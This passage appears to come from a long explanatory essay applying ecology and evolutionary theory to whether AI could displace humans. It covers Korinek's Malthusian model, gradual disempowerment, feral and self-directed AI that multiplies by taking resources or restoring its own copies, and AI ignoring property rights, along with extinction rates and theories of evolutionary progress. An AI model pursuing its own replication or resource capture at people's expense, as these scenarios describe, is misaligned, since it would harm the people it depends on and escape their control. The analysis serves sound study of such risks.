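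In the meadow, the overlap between the species is √(*ab*), which is √(0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.16. The mice's advantage is (*K*<sub>M</sub>/*K*<sub>V</sub>) × √(*a*/*b*), which is 10 × √0.1 ≈ 3.2. The voles survive as long as this advantage is below a threshold of 1 divided by the overlap, here about 6.3. Doubling the capacity for mice to 2,000 raises their advantage to 6.3, which is why that capacity was the limit. Raising *a* to 0.2 instead is worse for the voles because it raises the advantage to 6.3 and also doubles the overlap, which lowers the threshold to 3.2.

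*The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity* (2009) reports field experiments with annual plants that suggest niche differences matter a great deal. Without these differences, the species' calculated growth rates varied by several orders of magnitude, enough for some species to eliminate others quickly. In the real communities, species grew faster when they became rare, and even much weaker competitors persisted.

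The equations hold the capacities and effects constant, whereas real species evolve and move. They also include only the harm that species do to each other, although machines help people in many ways.

### Extinction in the fossil record

The fossil record shows how often species disappear, and sometimes why. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects estimates for fossil mammals that range from about 0.4 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. If the risk is constant, a species lasts between 560,000 and 2.5 million years on average at these rates. For hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median lifetime is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years.

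Such figures mix two kinds of ending. A species may die out, or it may change so much that palaeontologists give its later members a new name. If a shellfish's ribs become finer over a million years and a museum labels the early and late shells as different species, the early one has "gone extinct", although no population ever failed to reproduce. Biologists call this pseudoextinction. Humans could also end this way, for example by altering their own genes for long enough. Replacement by machines would not be pseudoextinction, because the machines would not be our biological descendants, even if they carried on much of our culture.

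The disappearance of one group and the rise of another also don't show that the second pushed out the first. Clams and brachiopods were long the textbook example of one group displacing another. Brachiopods have two shells and look rather like clams, but are not closely related to them. They were once very diverse, but clams have since become the more diverse group. In 1857 the naturalist Louis Agassiz took this as a sign that clams were generally superior, and later textbooks said that clams had gradually outcompeted brachiopods.

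Gould and Calloway (1980), in *Clams and brachiopods*, counted genera (groups of related species) through time and found that clams did not gradually replace brachiopods. The switch came from the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, which devastated the brachiopods and did relatively little harm to the clams. Before and after the extinction, the two groups' numbers tended to rise and fall together. If clams had been steadily displacing brachiopods, gains for clams should have matched losses for brachiopods. Afterward, the clams continued to increase while the brachiopods' numbers stayed roughly steady.

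Gould and Calloway acknowledged that some of the joint rise and fall may only reflect how much rock of each age survives. A count of genera also doesn't measure how much of the sea floor each group occupied, so clams may have crowded out brachiopods in many places without eliminating a genus. But the study does refute the inference that clams must have been outcompeting brachiopods all along because they are more numerous now.

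Competition does eliminate species in other cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some other hominins to extinction. Human activity has since caused far more extinctions. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900. At the background rate, nine would be expected to disappear between 1900 and 2050.

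### Evolutionary suicide

A population can also evolve its way to extinction without any rival species, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Suppose the trees on an island compete for light. A tree slightly taller than its neighbours shades them and leaves more seedlings, so selection keeps favouring height. But wood is expensive. If each tree puts a share *h* of its energy into its trunk, the island can support only

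1,000 × (1 − *h*)

trees. When *h* reaches one half, 500 trees remain, and any tree that saved energy by staying short would die in the shade. Now suppose the bees that pollinate the trees abandon an island with fewer than 200 of them. Once *h* passes 0.8, the bees leave and the trees set no more seed. In every generation up to that point, the taller trees had left more descendants.

The sudden threshold matters because without it, the trees would thin out gradually until they no longer shaded each other, and height would stop being an advantage.

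Evolutionary suicide is hard to observe in nature because the population has usually gone by the time anyone investigates. Tierra's long programs may be an example. If Ray was right that two populations died out because their programs had become too long to copy accurately, selection had favoured the trait that destroyed them. Feral AI might also drive itself extinct if it multiplied by taking electricity from the people who keep the grid running, but its extinction would not undo the harm to those people.

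### "Nearly all species have died out"

More than 99 per cent of the species that have ever existed are extinct, and humans will almost certainly join them eventually. If a species runs any constant risk of extinction, its chance of surviving forever is zero. But we can't infer from this when or why humans will die out. At the highest of the mammal rates above, a species has about one chance in 5,600 of dying out in the next century.

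Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival so far to limit how large the natural risk can be. If the yearly risk is *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

*e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>

A species with an extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year has less than one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years. Humans have lasted that long, so their natural extinction risk is almost certainly lower. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is about one in ten, so a higher risk is unlikely but can't be ruled out. For the genus *Homo*, which has lasted two million years, the risk that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival is 1 in 870,000 a year.

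Only species that survive can do this calculation, which could bias the result. Even if most intelligent species died young, the few that lived to study fossils would all find a past without their own extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that such survivors would typically find a *short* past, because under a high risk only species that developed science quickly would live to use it. In their simplest model, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The record would be uninformative only if science could hardly have developed in much less than 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

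The limit covers asteroids, volcanoes and any other natural danger that has stayed constant or declined, including dangers nobody has identified, but it does not cover new ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious natural limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention artificial general intelligence among the future dangers that people should be slow to dismiss. Our ancestors never competed with machines, so neither their survival nor the extinction of trilobites is evidence of whether we would win.

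### Korinek's economy of people and machines

To apply the idea of competition to machines, we have to know what people and machines both need. Economists have begun to describe this competition in biological terms. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) asks whether AI agents will become a "successor species that eventually displaces us as the economic apex predator". But a species can lose its place at the top of the food chain without dying out.

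The economist Anton Korinek worked out when people would. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines as the same kind of thing. Both work, both use up resources to maintain themselves, and both multiply if they get more than they need. The model borrows from Thomas Malthus the idea that a population grows until its members can only just support themselves. In the simplest version, output is

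*Y* = *T*<sup>α</sup> (*A*<sub>h</sub>*L*<sub>h</sub> + *A*<sub>m</sub>*L*<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>

*T* is something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. *L*<sub>h</sub> and *L*<sub>m</sub> are the numbers of humans and machines, and *A*<sub>h</sub> and *A*<sub>m</sub> measure how productive each one is. The exponent α sets how much *T* matters compared with labour.

Suppose there are 100 units of land, α is one half, and every human or machine needs one unit of output to keep going. A machine does the work of four people. Without machines, *L* people produce √(100 × *L*), which is just enough for all of them when *L* is 100. After machines arrive, the outcome depends on who owns the land.

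| | People | Machines | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| People own the land | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| Machines own the land | 0 | 400 | 400 |

If people own the land, they benefit from adding machines until one more would produce only what it consumes. The economy can then support more people than before, but a person's labour earns only a quarter of what that person needs, and rent covers the rest. If machines own the land, people receive no rent. With 400 machines at work, a person's labour adds one eighth of a unit of output, so nobody can live on wages.

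The machines are "fitter" workers than people in both rows, and equally productive, but the human population is 133 in one row and zero in the other. Only ownership differs. The fitter population therefore does not always replace the other, and in the row with 133 people, the machines' productivity allows the extra 33 to exist.

Korinek then lets machine productivity grow without limit. The number of humans falls to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

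- People keep ownership of everything, as in the middle row of the table.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce things that go into what people consume.
- Machines need something that only human labour can help produce.

The condition about scarce things is an extreme niche difference, like that between mice and voles that share no foods. Training people to work a little faster would only reduce the fitness difference, which would delay their exclusion. The condition about human labour has no counterpart in the competition equations, in which neither species needs the other.

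Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, illustrates the loss of this last protection with horses. Horses and people lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms and the American horse population collapsed. Horses have not gone extinct, because some people like them. Humans start from a better position because, unlike horses, they own the fields, but this advantage lasts only as long as they keep that ownership.

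*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, describes how AI could reduce the human population. At first, AI mostly uses things people care little about, such as silicon, and nearly everyone gains. Later, AI systems multiply and bid up the price of land and energy. Human numbers could then fall without famine, because many couples would decide they could not afford enough children to replace themselves. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a human "reservation", a share of scarce resources that people may use but not sell to AI. The ban would be necessary because AI could outbid other humans, and impatient owners would be tempted to sell.

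The model's weakest assumption is Malthus's, that people have more children as they become richer. Over the past two centuries people in rich countries have had fewer, so the 133 people in the table are not a forecast. The calculation for the bottom row is more robust, because people who can't afford food die, whatever they would have chosen. Another assumption is that AI systems keep what they earn and spend it on themselves, but at present their earnings go to companies and shareholders. Korinek and Stiglitz also point out in a footnote that the reservation has a weakness, because sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights.

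### Gradual disempowerment

In Korinek's model, people lose everything if they lose the land, but the model does not explain how they would lose it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers an explanation that requires neither an AI rebellion nor a sudden leap in ability. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

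If AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure to serve them weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. Companies and countries that keep humans in charge might lose to those that don't. Attempts to protect people in one area may harm them in another. For example, if citizens live on payments from a government that taxes AI, the government gains power over them and no longer depends on their work.

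This is partly a selection argument, though it concerns competition among firms and states rather than selfishness in AI systems. A firm with slow human managers shrinks while its rival grows, and the overall outcome can come about without anyone wanting it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy, like the people in the town with 9,000 robots. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, which is closer to what happened to the voles. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, but relative disempowerment could also continue indefinitely without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which humans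 might stay numerous and prosperous but still be permanently disempowered if they had lost meaningful influence and had no realistic way to regain it.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest part of the argument. If output grows much faster than AI's demand for land, people could live on a tiny share of that output. One per cent of an economy a thousand times larger than today's is still ten times today's economy. But this applies only to goods whose supply can grow. If food requires land and AI competes for the same land, people could have plenty of entertainment and still be unable to afford food.

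Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society in such scenarios slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down, although people have often organised against technologies and redirected them. People also react to what they expect, so fear of being replaced could cause a major conflict long before AI could replace anyone.

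Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider it. They expect AI-run police and armies to make protest less effective, and companies to use their wealth to shape public opinion. The historical examples of successful resistance come from times when resisters could withhold their labour, a power Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Opposition would therefore have the best chance early, while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but some of the alternatives he describes are violent.

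### Parasites, predators and mammoths

Boudry offers a more general reason to doubt that AI would eliminate humans. He writes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. When prey become scarce, predators starve, and the surviving prey recover, as the hosts in Tierra did.

He concedes an exception in a footnote. Late in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, humans drove several large animals to extinction. Mammoths and giant ground sloths were among those that vanished, though researchers still dispute how much the climate contributed. Predators usually go hungry when their prey becomes rare, but people may have escaped this check because they could eat other things. A hunter who also eats deer and berries can go on killing every mammoth he meets. Large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can wipe them out. If hunters kill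 just enough to shrink a population of 10,000 by 1 per cent a year, only one animal is left after about 900 years.

Boudry thinks the exception does not apply to AI, because the mammoths were large, dumb animals facing a uniquely intelligent species, whereas feral AI would have to compete with benign, domesticated AI working for humans. People have other advantages over mammoths. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where humans live, and defeat our attempts to learn about it and respond.

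These are good reasons to expect feral AI to meet more resistance than Stone Age hunters did. But the defence works only as long as the domesticated systems are capable enough and stay on our side, and it does not address gradual disempowerment, in which the obedient systems displace us. Boudry's rule is also about parasites and predators, which need their victims. It does not cover competitors such as mice and voles in a crowded meadow, where the mice lose nothing if the voles die out.

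Kulveit and colleagues make a related point about ideologies. One that killed all its believers would once have died with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. If AI systems can also transmit an ideology, it may survive without human believers, as the hunters survived without mammoths.

The outcome therefore depends mainly on how long AI will need people. Lo and Zhao (2026) model this dependence mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They call an AI system aligned if it spends some of its resources on helping humans, and self-directed if it spends them all on its own replication. Selection can preserve helping even though it leaves fewer resources for replication, because copies of one system share weights and data centres and may all fail together. If humans then restore mainly the copies that have helped them, a lineage that includes some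 helpers is more likely to survive.

Suppose a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies in a normal round and an aligned one leaves 1.5. In one round out of ten, a failure destroys every copy and humans restore only the aligned ones. Over ten rounds, an entirely aligned lineage grows about 38-fold (1.5<sup>9</sup>), while an entirely self-directed one dies out. A lineage in which 40 per cent of copies are aligned grows by a factor of 1.8 in each normal round and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in the bad one, so it grows about 79-fold overall. No other mixture does better. Selection therefore favours some alignment in this example, but if people need half of all AI systems to be helpful in order to survive, 40 per cent is too few. If AI learns to restore its own copies, the entirely self-directed lineage grows the most, by a factor of 512.

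Lo and Zhao reach the same conclusions in general form. Alignment survives only if humans accurately identify the helpful systems and AI remains dependent on humans, and selection may favour too little alignment for humans to survive. People may also stop checking which systems deserve restoration, because checking takes effort while everyone shares the benefits, so those who leave it to others do better. Each person would gain an advantage that harmed them all, as happened with the trees that kept growing taller.

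Lo and Zhao's model assumes that self-directed AI harms humans, so it isn't evidence that such AI would. Its most reassuring result concerns AI that can't restore itself. Such AI declines as people decline, and under the model's assumptions it never drives the human population to zero, even if selection favours no alignment at all. AI remains in this position as long as people make its chips and repair its power stations.

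## Whether evolution has a direction or an endpoint

Extinction ends a lineage, but people who describe AI as the next stage of evolution, or as its culmination, usually have some other kind of end in mind. The word "endpoint" can mean at least four things here:

- A population has reached the best form available to it.
- A lineage has stopped changing.
- Evolution has arrived at a goal it was always heading for.
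- Biological evolution has given way to another process.

Horseshoe crabs have looked much the same for well over a hundred million years, but nobody thinks they are perfect or that evolution was aiming at them. If machines took over from biological life, that would not have to be an endpoint, because the machines might go on changing faster than anything before them.

### Why selection may stop climbing

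In 1932 Sewall Wright pictured fitness as a landscape. Each point stands for a combination of genes, and its height stands for the fitness of organisms with that combination. Selection tends to move a population uphill. At the top of a hill, every small change lowers fitness, so selection removes new variants and keeps the population there. A higher hill may stand across a valley, but organisms in the valley would be less fit, so selection alone won't move the population across.

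The human eye is probably stuck with a flawed layout. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, which gives each eye a blind spot. The fibres in an octopus's eye run behind the cells, so it has no blind spot. Rewiring our eyes would presumably take many steps that made vision worse, and natural selection tends to remove such changes. Engineers can get through such steps more easily because they can put up with prototypes that don't work.

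Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from his 1930 book, seems to promise endless improvement instead. It states that selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, and a variance is never negative. A simple version follows from the Price equation. If the trait *z* is fitness itself, the covariance of *w* and *z* is just the variance of *w*, so with faithful copying and constant conditions

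Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*) / *w̄*

For the three programs that leave 1, 2 and 3 copies, this gives the same first rise of 0.33 as before. In the next three rounds the average rises by 0.24, 0.15 and 0.09, because the slower programs become rare and the variance shrinks. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, so it can continue only if new variants appear.

Fisher also knew that the theorem left out the effect of a worsening environment, which he expected to cancel most of the gain in fitness. He counted the evolution of other organisms as part of the environment. Suppose users' disks are full, so the average program leaves exactly one copy. Selection can keep making programs faster, but average fitness stays at 1 because every program's rivals get faster too.

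In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen worked out how long thousands of fossil genera and families had lasted, and found that within a group the risk of extinction hardly depended on age. If half the genera in a group disappear within ten million years, about half of the survivors disappear within the next ten million. If genera got steadily better at surviving, a smaller share would disappear in the second period. Pigliucci and Müller cite Van Valen for the point that natural selection apparently doesn't make lineages better and better adapted over time, although one would expect it to.

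Van Valen proposed that each species' improvement makes life harder for the others, so all of them must keep evolving to hold their place. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. The robot predators and prey that went through one strategy after another behaved this way. The fossils support Van Valen's explanation less strongly than they support the pattern, because asteroids and changes in climate could also kill old and young genera alike. Later studies have found that age does affect the risk of extinction in some groups.

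If Van Valen was right, competing species need never stop changing, and they need not get any better at surviving either.

### Lenski's twelve flasks

The Red Queen hypothesis applies only when a population's rivals also evolve. Since 1988, Richard Lenski, who also led the Avida experiment, has kept *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, in flasks to test whether a population would eventually stop improving in a constant environment.

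*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure, which uses twelve populations of bacteria. Every 24 hours, the researchers move 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample, and the bacteria in it remain alive.

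Researchers can thaw an ancestor and let it compete with its own descendants. A genetic marker makes the colonies of one competitor red and those of the other white, so the researchers can count both before and after the competition. Fitness is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestors'. A fitness of 1.5 means that the descendants double three times while the ancestors double twice.

In 2013 Michael Wiser and two colleagues published the results for the first 50,000 generations. Fitness had risen quickly at first and then more and more slowly. They fitted two curves to the data, with *t* as the number of generations. One was a hyperbola,

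*w* = 1 + 0.7007 × *t* / (*t* + 4,431)

and the other a power law,

*w* = (1 + 0.00515 × *t*)<sup>0.095</sup>

The hyperbola has a ceiling of about 1.70, because *t* / (*t* + 4,431) never reaches 1. The power law has no ceiling, but progress along it becomes extremely slow, since the total elapsed time must eventually increase about tenfold for each further gain of 24 per cent.

| Generations | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
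| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 1.70 | 4.34 |

The power law fitted the data better than the hyperbola and also made better predictions. When Wiser's team used only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later results accurately, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the bacteria gained 5.1 per cent, compared with the 3.9 per cent predicted by the power law and the 1.3 per cent predicted by the hyperbola.

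Wiser's team attributed the slowing to two causes. A helpful mutation tends to add less to a bacterium that is already very fit. These bacteria also reproduce without sex, so two lineages with different helpful mutations can't combine them, and one lineage has to outcompete the other. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing curve alone hardly distinguishes between rival models, including some in which mutations don't affect each other.

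A curve without a ceiling also does not prove that the bacteria's fitness can rise without limit. There must be some physical limit to how fast a cell can divide, although Lenski and colleagues calculated that millions of further generations would only bring these bacteria to growth rates that some other species already achieve. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, re-analysed the 2013 data and found that the power law explained 70 per cent of the variation and the hyperbola 68 per cent. The power law also fit better when they measured fitness per day instead of per generation. In yeast, *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* found the power law the most probable model but could not rule out models with a ceiling.

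Fink and Manhart also found that which of the twelve populations was fittest depended on which of their two measures of fitness they used. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that the advantage of many early mutations in the experiment changed with how common their competitors were. So even in a flask that Lenski designed to be as simple as possible, the fitness landscape changes a little as the population evolves.

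The smooth curves also leave out the experiment's biggest surprise, which was that one population began to eat citrate. The medium contains citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it under these conditions. Mauger (2025), in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*, recounts that bacteria in one flask began to do so in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, and multiplied so much that the flask became visibly cloudier. The standard test no longer works on that population, so Lenski and colleagues had to exclude it. The power law describes bacteria getting better at living on glucose, and nobody could have used it to predict that they would start eating a second food.

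The experiment had passed 82,000 generations by 2025, with no sign that a population in constant conditions soon reaches its best form or stops changing.

### Human evolution since farming

Ancient DNA gives good evidence that human evolution has continued, at least in West Eurasia, though people sometimes suppose that culture halted it because we now adapt by inventing things. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for alleles that selection had made more or less common. Dutchen (2026) reports in *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution* that their nearly 16,000 ancient genomes show selection on hundreds of genes in the past 10,000 years, whereas earlier work had found only dozens.

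The difficulty was telling selection from migration. Suppose 10 per cent of the copies of a gene in a valley's population are a particular allele, and then farmers arrive among whom 70 per cent are. If the newcomers make up half of the later population, the allele's frequency rises to 40 per cent even if its carriers survived no better than anyone else. *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (2024), an earlier version of the work, explains that the method tests for a consistent trend over time. Migration changes the frequencies of many alleles at once, in proportion to the newcomers' share of the ancestry, whereas selection keeps changing the frequency of a particular allele in the same direction.

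Ten thousand years is roughly 350 human generations, which is long enough for small advantages to matter. If carriers of an allele leave 1 per cent more descendants per copy in each generation, the ratio of that allele to its alternative grows by a factor of 1.01<sup>350</sup>, or about 33. An allele that starts at a frequency of 1 per cent then reaches about 25 per cent.

More than half of the genes have known links to disease risk or other traits today, but the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* notes that it is not yet clear why each was useful in prehistory. The study also covers only West Eurasia. In Whalen's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating*, David Reich, one of the researchers, asks how far East Asia, East Africa and the Americas will show similar patterns. The 10,000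 years of data also do not settle what has happened since the arrival of antibiotics and contraception. Selection can continue even in a society where nearly everyone grows up, because people still have different numbers of children.

From the start of farming through the rise of cities, writing and metal tools, culture seems to have changed which genes were useful without stopping selection on genes.

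### Huxley's single thread

The mathematical models of the modern synthesis had no term for a goal, and most of its founders did not want one. Some founders still believed in progress, especially Julian Huxley. He defined it as a rise in the upper level of "biological efficiency", meaning control over the environment and independence from it. Only the upper level has to rise, so a tapeworm that has lost its gut doesn't count against his claim that evolution has produced progress.

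In the last chapter of *Evolution* (1942), Huxley argued that only the human line could still progress. The next step after warm blood and parental care was conceptual thought, and he believed only one kind of animal could have reached it. Its ancestors had to live in trees, which gave them hands and good eyesight, and then come down to the ground, where life was more varied and intelligence more useful. They also had to bear one child at a time, because a long childhood for learning was impossible otherwise. In his view, every other group had specialised and run into a "blind alley", and even ants and bees had made no advance for tens of millions of years. If humans died out, he thought apes were extremely unlikely to take the step again, though human breeders might conceivably produce a talking chimpanzee.

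Huxley describes the route our ancestors took and then treats it as the only one. It may be, but one example isn't enough to establish that. His conclusion is also narrower than his definition of progress. By that definition, a lineage of machines that controlled its surroundings better than we do would count as progress, and Butler had more or less proposed such a lineage in 1863. Yet Huxley wrote that progress now depended on "the human germ-plasm".

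Julian Huxley did not think evolution had a purpose. Its apparent purpose, he wrote, was as much the work of blind forces as the fall of a stone, and "Purposes in life are made, not found." Progress could continue, but only if people planned it. The Harvard Crimson's *Man Alone Able to Progress* reports him telling an audience in February 1942 that conscious reasoning and design could speed up progress, "as in the case of machines". Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, finds a tension in his thinking, because he sometimes wrote as if continued progress were destined and sometimes as if it depended entirely on human effort.

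Much of the direction came from Huxley himself, as his plans show. He hoped to raise average intelligence by breeding, and speculated that if a few "highly endowed" men fathered the whole next generation, humans might develop castes, some of them with altruistic instincts. He also wanted scientists to take telepathy seriously as a faculty that might be developed. We can learn from fossils that brains grew larger in some lineages, but not whether we should continue the trend.

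### Teilhard's goal and Simpson's dissent

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who had worked on the fossils of Peking Man, believed that evolution has a goal. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he argued that matter tends to become more complex and that consciousness grows with complexity. In his account, life had covered the Earth with a biosphere, and human thought was now covering it with a "noosphere", a layer of minds in ever closer contact. He expected these minds to converge on a final unity that he called the Omega Point. He believed that Omega already existed, drew evolution towards itself, and was ultimately God.

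Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who writes about the far future, points out in *Permanence* (2005) that for most of his life Teilhard thought intelligence elsewhere in the universe too improbable to be worth discussing, though he is often remembered as a prophet of cosmic intelligence. Teilhard did, however, refuse to accept that human consciousness was an accident. Ćirković lists George Gaylord Simpson among the critics of this kind of view.

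Simpson was the synthesis's leading palaeontologist and knew Teilhard personally. In *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949) he examined several things people call progress, including dominance, spread into new environments, complexity and control over surroundings. He found that each had increased in some lineages and decreased or stayed level in others, and that no single kind of progress ran through the whole history of life. Humans rank high on many of these scales, but Simpson insisted that they were unplanned. When Teilhard's book appeared in English, Simpson treated its argument as mysticism that evolutionary science could not support.

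Simpson seems right about this. An attraction from the future would be a cause in addition to mutation, selection and drift, and Teilhard never explained how anyone could detect it. If complexity rises for ordinary reasons, the Omega Point isn't needed to explain it.

### Complexity with a floor

Still, the most complex organisms alive today are more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this would happen even if evolution had no bias towards complexity. Life had to begin near the minimum complexity possible for a living thing, and from there lineages could become more complex but hardly any simpler.

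Suppose 1,024 lineages all start at level 1, the minimum. At each step, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay because they can't go lower.

| Level of complexity | At the start | After two steps | After four steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,024 | 512 | 384 |
| 2 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
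| 4 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Average | 1 | 1.75 | 2.19 |

Average and maximum complexity both rise, although no lineage above the minimum is more likely to gain complexity than to lose it. The simplest level still holds more lineages than any other. Gould thought real life followed this pattern, since bacteria are still by far the most numerous organisms, and he regarded humans as part of the thin tail of the distribution.

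Gould's model predicts that lineages well above the minimum complexity will get simpler about as often as they get more complex. He cited work by Daniel McShea, who had compared the backbones of ancestral and descendant mammals and found no general drift towards complexity, but his study covered only one structure in one class of animals. Selection favours complexity in some circumstances, as it did in Avida when organisms earned energy by performing complex functions. In Tierra, where shorter programs copied themselves faster, selection produced a program about a quarter as long as the ancestor. Gould's argument shows that a rise in maximum complexity is not evidence of a general drive towards complexity, though it doesn't rule out such a drive in particular lineages.

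### When another process takes over

A change from one evolutionary process to another does not require a goal or a general trend. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, proposed one such change in 2003 while thinking about extraterrestrial life. He argued that on any planet where intelligence has existed for a long time, cultural evolution will matter more than biological evolution because it is much faster. His "Intelligence Principle" holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the central driving force of cultural evolution, and that to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be. Dick reasoned that this would eventually lead to artificial minds, so most intelligence in the universe may be "postbiological".

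Such a process would have had plenty of time. Ćirković cites estimates that the Earth-like planets of our galaxy are 6.4 billion years old on average, nearly two billion years older than the Earth. The principle is doubtful, though, because nothing in the theory of cultural evolution requires people to improve whatever can be improved. They copy what succeeds and change things towards what they want, and greater intelligence may be dangerous or unwelcome, or take too many resources. Dick could reply that societies that neglect intelligence lose to those that don't. This may well be true, but the principle would then be a hypothesis about competition, and it could fail where nobody competes or where societies agree on limits.

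The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented a similar idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as a sequence of six epochs, each of which stores information in a new way.

1. Physics and chemistry store it in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. Biology stores it in DNA.
3. Brains store it in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology stores it in the designs of hardware and software.
5. Human intelligence merges with technology.
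6. Intelligence spreads through the matter and energy of the universe.

Kurzweil thought each epoch moved faster by using the products of the previous one. His fifth epoch differs from Moravec's takeover because people would become part of the new process instead of being left behind. But the first four epochs are history and the last two are forecasts, and putting them in one numbered list makes the forecasts look better supported than they are. The sequence also depends on tracking the newest store of information. The second epoch never ended if we track the number of individuals instead, since bacteria still outnumber everything with a brain.

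### Intelligence as a phase

Ćirković has explored whether Dick's process might run backwards. His 2005 paper treats an idea from Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Permanence* as a serious answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of older civilisations. In the novel, astrobiologists have found that species can travel between the stars for millions of years and still lose their self-awareness.

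The reasoning is ordinary adaptationism, the view that selection explains most traits. Intelligence is one trait among others, and a species keeps it only while it helps the species survive and reproduce. A technological species adapts through machines and institutions, which wars and breakdowns can disrupt. Crocodiles need only swim and eat, so in the long run they take back the swamp that people drained. Conscious thought is also most useful for problems that a species has not yet mastered. We once had to think hard about throwing a spear and now do it without calculation. Schroeder imagines that physics and engineering could also stop requiring conscious thought, until creatures maintain their technology by instinct or do without it.

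Animals do lose organs that use a lot of energy and are no longer useful. Cave fish have lost their eyes, and a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. But this does not show that a technological species would lose its intelligence. A species that depends on machines is under selection to keep whatever abilities the machines require, and a species that can edit its genes or program its descendants may value intelligence enough to preserve it. The scenario also requires Schroeder's creatures to become so well adapted that they meet no new problems, whereas Lenski's bacteria were still improving after tens of thousands of generations in the same sugar solution. Ćirković does not endorse the scenario and says it has flaws. It is useful as a counterexample to Dick because it applies the same theory of evolution and gets the opposite result by changing one assumption about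 which traits are advantageous.

In *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018), Ćirković asks what might follow a postbiological stage. He argues that in many scenarios the products of culture would eventually merge back into nature until nobody could tell them apart. A search for alien machines might then overlook them. In *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* (2026), Vinn similarly argues that sufficiently advanced minds, with perfect memory and direct contact with one another, would have no use for a technological civilisation and would abandon it. The most advanced minds in the universe might then live without one, as the least advanced do.

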